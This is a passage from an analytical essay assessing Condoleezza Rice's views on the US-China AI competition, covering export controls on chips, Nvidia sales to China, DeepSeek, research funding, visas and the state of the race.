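The SETR foreword makes a stronger case for cooperation than Rice usually does when she discusses the race. It warns against naivety about Chinese espionage and intellectual property theft, but calls scientific cooperation with China "essential today" for reducing shared risks, such as an AI-enabled disaster in nuclear command and control or conflict in outer space. It also points to the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists and policymakers worked on arms control and safety measures while their countries' missiles were aimed at each other's cities. The wording is collective, so it shows the position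 of a project Rice helps lead and not necessarily her own emphasis.

Gina Raimondo, who oversaw the chip export controls as President Biden's commerce secretary, argues in *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI* (2026) that America has to "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with China on the risks. Later that October, she told a forum in New Delhi that no country, company or industry can manage AI alone, according to 凤凰网's *曾主掌对华芯片管制的美前商务部长，喊话AI全球合作* (2026), a Chinese news report. She added that she wasn't asking anyone to slow down. Raimondo and Rice both want America to win and worry about workers, but Raimondo wants countries to agree on common standards, while Rice relies more on the right country leading.

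Ferguson would go much further than either of them. He wants an arms control agreement covering AI, with a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos, and he thinks China has reason to negotiate now because it is behind. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) oppose such an agreement in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*.

In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to two modest steps, a dialogue about AI and a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to the ChinaTechNews report *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither side has promised to slow down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and Trump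 said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

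If Rice is right about COVID, the incident channel has a weakness, because it depends on Beijing admitting that something has gone wrong. Washington had a similar problem with Moscow, but it could count Soviet missile silos from satellites instead of taking the Kremlin's word. Nobody has an equally good way to check what a Chinese laboratory is doing with an unreleased model.

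## How does she think the United States can stay ahead, and do export controls work?

Rice would slow China with narrow restrictions on technology, but she expects the United States to stay ahead mainly through research and talented people. She claims only that export controls delay Chinese AI developers without stopping them, and the evidence largely supports her.

### How advanced chips came to depend on Taiwan

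In her October 2024 Hoover Institution interview, Rice asked how the high end of the semiconductor industry, which Intel and other American companies created, "somehow ends up in Taiwan, which is vulnerable to China". She also mentioned batteries and suggested that integration with China had perhaps gone too far.

That explanation fits batteries better than chips. Morris Chang founded TSMC in Taiwan in 1987 to manufacture chips that other companies had designed, which spared them the enormous cost of building factories. Nvidia, whose chips dominate AI, has never owned one. American companies came to rely on Taiwan by dividing the work among friendly economies, which they could have done even if Washington had kept China isolated. That reliance is dangerous because China claims the island.

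The same division of labour gives Washington its leverage. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former US official, describes an American system in which chips are designed in the United States and made largely in Taiwan. TSMC needs American tools and customers, so it follows American rules about which Chinese companies it can supply. But a blockade of Taiwan would cut off much of the American chip supply as well.

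### What the controls are meant to do

Training a leading AI model takes a huge number of calculations, which developers spread over thousands of chips. With fewer or slower chips, a developer has to train smaller models, wait longer or run fewer experiments, and it can serve fewer users. The US government therefore restricts the sale of advanced chips to China. It also restricts the sale of the machines that make them, because China could otherwise make its own.

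The most important of these machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, credits the first Trump administration with pioneering "choke point" restrictions by keeping ASML's machines out of China. The Biden administration extended the approach to chips in October 2022. According to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), the Biden administration knew the controls could hurt Nvidia's sales and that it would have to press allies to comply.

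In her 2024 essay, Rice rejected broad sanctions on China but wrote that targeted ones "may slow Beijing's military and technological progress, at least for a while". That passage doesn't mention chips. Her clearest reported judgement on chip controls is from June 2026, when, according to Funds Society's paraphrase, she told BNY's conference that they were part of the reason for America's lead in cutting-edge innovation.

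### Selling Nvidia's chips to China

By then President Trump had loosened the controls. In August 2025 he confirmed that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their China sales in return for export licences. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth, told Fortune (2025) that what China could buy now depended on "political whim and personalist politics", which she called ruinous for export controls.

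That December, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its second-best chip, the H200, to China. A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said it was six times better than the best chip then available to China. In PBS's *Chips for China*, the historian Chris Miller gave two reasons for the reversal. Trump had come to believe the revenue was in the national interest, and some people in Washington hoped that selling China more chips would discourage it from developing its own.

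The administration approved the sales in January 2026 with new security requirements, according to AM 590 The Answer's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. The next month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a hearing that Nvidia "must live with" the licence terms. When asked whether he trusted the Chinese to obey the limits on using the chips, he deferred to Trump, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026).

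Rice does not appear to have said publicly whether she supports these sales. She discussed the "ripple effects of chip export controls" on the Big Technology Podcast in July 2025, but that was five months before the H200 decision. She has interviewed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, for the Hoover Institution series *Only in America*, and they talked at length about his childhood, his years at Stanford and the risk he took in founding the company. Her general position doesn't show whether she would support the sales. If controls helped America get ahead, selling China a much better chip looks like a mistake, but someone who expects their effect to wear off might prefer to have the revenue.

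### Have the controls worked?

Huang says export controls have failed. In May 2026 he said that China has "all the chips they need" and that its chipmaker Huawei was flourishing in Nvidia's absence, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’*. McGuire sees signs that the controls are working and doubts that Huawei can catch up. Estevez, the former official who ran the controls, also says they work. He argues in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work* that they hamper China and raise its costs. Neither Huang nor Estevez is neutral, since Huang wants to sell chips and Estevez is defending his own policy.

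Better evidence is that Chinese companies have gone to a lot of trouble to use American chips. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China and also provides Chinese companies with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia.

On 3 December, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). He also said that Nvidia had complied with the controls, and a Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by him or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (December 2026). Smuggling shows that some chips get past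 the controls, but it also suggests that the controls hurt China, because there would be little reason to smuggle chips if China had all it needed.

Renting chips was a bigger gap because the rules covered physical exports but not use over the internet. Representative Michael Lawler told Congress that this gave China "a real tool to sidestep" them. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring overseas data centres that serve companies in China and several other countries to identify their end users. Tang reports that the department also added licensing requirements for chip sales to five countries where the risk of diversion is high, including Malaysia and Singapore. In the same year, the administration also approved the sale of powerful American chips directly to China.

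Better algorithms also weaken the controls by letting developers do more with the same chips. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in what models can do. Most of the models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. Roughly 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, could do that many calculations in three months. A large Chinese company could plausibly get access to 30,000 such chips, so the controls are unlikely to prevent a single training run of this size. They can still limit how many customers a company serves and how many experiments it runs. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

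Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a developer with one-sixth of the leader's computing power would reach the same level about a year later, if it could use the same algorithms. This simplified calculation fits Rice's phrase "at least for a while."

The closest precedent is CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for more than four decades. Companies evaded its controls too. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers, and the sales became public only in 1987. Soviet computing still fell far behind, but central planning would have held it back anyway, so it's hard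 to say how much of the gap CoCom caused.

Export controls are harder to use against China than they were against the Soviet Union because China has its own large electronics industry and far more money. CoCom's members also agreed on a common list of restricted goods. Washington has no equivalent arrangement for China and has to persuade the Netherlands and Japan to join each new restriction.

### What she took from DeepSeek

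After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, Rice and Amy Zegart wrote in a Fox News op-ed that "this moment is game on, not game over". They said American researchers were already taking the model apart and would use its engineering advances themselves. They called DeepSeek a "near-miss", a surprise that was unlikely to give China a lasting advantage, but warned that the United States might be less lucky next time. They argued that part of the problem is that American spy agencies have always focused on other countries and have never become good at comparing foreign technology with what American companies can do.

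DeepSeek also raised doubts about how much the best chips matter. The foreword to Stanford University's SETR 2026 cites DeepSeek to warn against "frontier bias", the assumption that important technologies come only from the most advanced part of a field. The warning is fair, but DeepSeek did not build a leading model for $6 million, as is often claimed. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, point out that the figure covered only the final training run and that experts put the computing costs closer to half a billion dollars. DeepSeek also used Nvidia's chips, and the policy researcher Tim Fist told Congress in 2025 that this dependence gave the United States leverage.

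At BNY's conference, Rice reportedly said that none of DeepSeek's scientists had studied outside China. Research by Zegart and Johnston at her own institution contradicts this. They traced the careers of the people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers and found institutional histories for 201. Of these, 111 had studied and worked only in China, and 49 had been affiliated with an American institution. The SETR foreword gives the correct figure, "more than half", so either Rice overstated it or Funds Society dropped a qualifier.

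She may be less wrong than these numbers suggest, because some of the study's career histories look doubtful. They come from OpenAlex, a database of academic publications, and place current DeepSeek authors at Boston Children's Hospital and the drug company Otsuka. They also show a Wenfeng Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, but DeepSeek's founder, who has that name, studied at Zhejiang University and built his career in China. The database has probably merged some people who share a name, which would inflate the number with foreign experience.

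Either way, China can now train excellent AI researchers at home, as Rice argued. Zegart and Johnston conclude that export controls and spending on computing can't solve this problem by themselves.

### Research money

Rice recommended more research money before she became Hoover's director. In Fox Business' *US can trump China innovation*, she called for a 25 percent increase in the budget of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine, to support AI. The article is undated but describes *To Build a Better World*, published in September 2019, as her new book, so the interview is probably from that autumn, before her 2020 conversation with Fei-Fei Li. The NSF's budget was then about $8 billion, so she was asking for roughly $2 billion more a year.

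She conceded in the same interview that China's access to large amounts of data would speed up its progress. But she said that "we can't out China, China" and that America's strength was "innovation from below".

By July 2025, when she spoke to Kantrowitz, she was defending the money universities already had. The SETR foreword repeats her "no plan B" warning and explains why. Basic research takes years or decades to pay off and often fails, so investors who need a return won't fund enough of it. Only the federal government can make large, risky investments of this kind. Google, for instance, grew out of an NSF grant to Stanford professors studying digital libraries in 1993.

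According to the foreword, federal spending on research and development fell from 1.86 percent of GDP in 1964 to 0.66 percent in 2016. Starting in 1964 makes the fall look worse, because spending on the Apollo moon programme was then near its peak. The figures also include development work, such as on rockets and weapons, so they are a poor measure of basic research. American companies have since greatly increased their own research spending. The SETR team welcomes this but doesn't consider it a substitute for federal funding, because most of the money goes into products.

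The United States still spends more on basic research than China, but Chinese spending is growing six times faster. The foreword projects that China will overtake the United States by the end of the decade. A year earlier, Rice and Zegart had written in an op-ed that this would happen "in a decade". The projection assumes that both countries' spending keeps changing as it did between 2012 and 2024, and it leaves out the Trump administration's proposed cuts to federal research for 2026, which would bring the date forward. But China started from a low base, where fast growth is easier. If its economy struggles as much as Rice expects, its research budget may not keep growing at this rate.

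Funding research is a slow way to compete in AI, which moves so fast that Li jokes about a six-week frontier. Universities have also lost much of their place in the field. The foreword contrasts Princeton, which in 2024 planned to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips for about $9 million, with Meta, which planned to have 350,000 at a cost of $10 billion. More than 70 percent of those who earned AI doctorates at American universities in 2022 went to work in industry. More federal money wouldn't close the gap with industry, but it would help universities train the next generation and test companies' models independently. Rice's argument for basic research is stronger in fields like quantum computing and synthetic biology, where much of the fundamental work remains.

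### Talent and visas

Rice wants America to keep attracting foreign students, including Chinese ones. She discussed visas and immigration in her 2025 Big Technology Podcast interview, and the SETR foreword treats recruiting and keeping talented foreigners as a matter of national security. It also calls for better American schools.

Keeping foreign researchers is harder than admitting them. By Zegart and Johnston's count, 31 of the 49 DeepSeek researchers with American experience had spent just one year in the United States, and only seven had come from China and stayed. The database may contain errors, but if these numbers are even roughly right, the United States helped train some of the people who built DeepSeek and then lost them. A student visa does little for American research if the graduate can't get a work visa or doesn't want to stay.

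### Who is ahead

In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics divides the contest into three races: for the most capable models, for adoption at home and for adoption abroad. Rice says the United States leads the first and China leads the other two.

She is right about the first. The strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind.

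Good evidence also supports her claim about adoption abroad, at least for open-weight models. The best of these are now Chinese. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, led all open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, Sebastian Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Chinese models are spreading inside the United States too. In November, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting them because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026). The chairs want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure,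 and to build up American alternatives.

Export controls may have contributed to this. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* says Chinese developers are interested in goals other than reaching the frontier partly because of constraints on their industry, and also because of Beijing's priorities. A company that can't get enough chips has good reason to make its models efficient, and giving the models away lets other people supply the computing power to run them.

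Her claim that China is ahead in adoption at home is the weakest of the three. Chorzempa thinks China's lead may be smaller than many people assume. He cites an analysis in which Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, calls China's adoption of DeepSeek "shallow, narrow, and slow".

Ding also disagrees with Rice about what wins a technology race. His essay *The Innovation Fallacy*, published in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* as Rice's, argues that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. In his account of earlier industrial revolutions, the countries that pulled ahead were those that spread new technologies through the whole economy, whether or not they had invented them. If he is right, a few months' lead at the frontier matters less than Rice thinks, and so do the export controls that protect it. Washington would then do better to train large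 numbers of ordinary engineers and help ordinary companies use AI. Rice's call for serious spending on skills and job training would help with this, though she presents it mainly as something the country owes to workers whom globalisation left behind.

Sullivan disagrees about the idea of a race, because he thinks this one has no finish line. In that case, a control that delays China by a year is worth having only if the United States uses the year well, and officials will have to keep revising the rules as chips improve and buyers find new ways around them.
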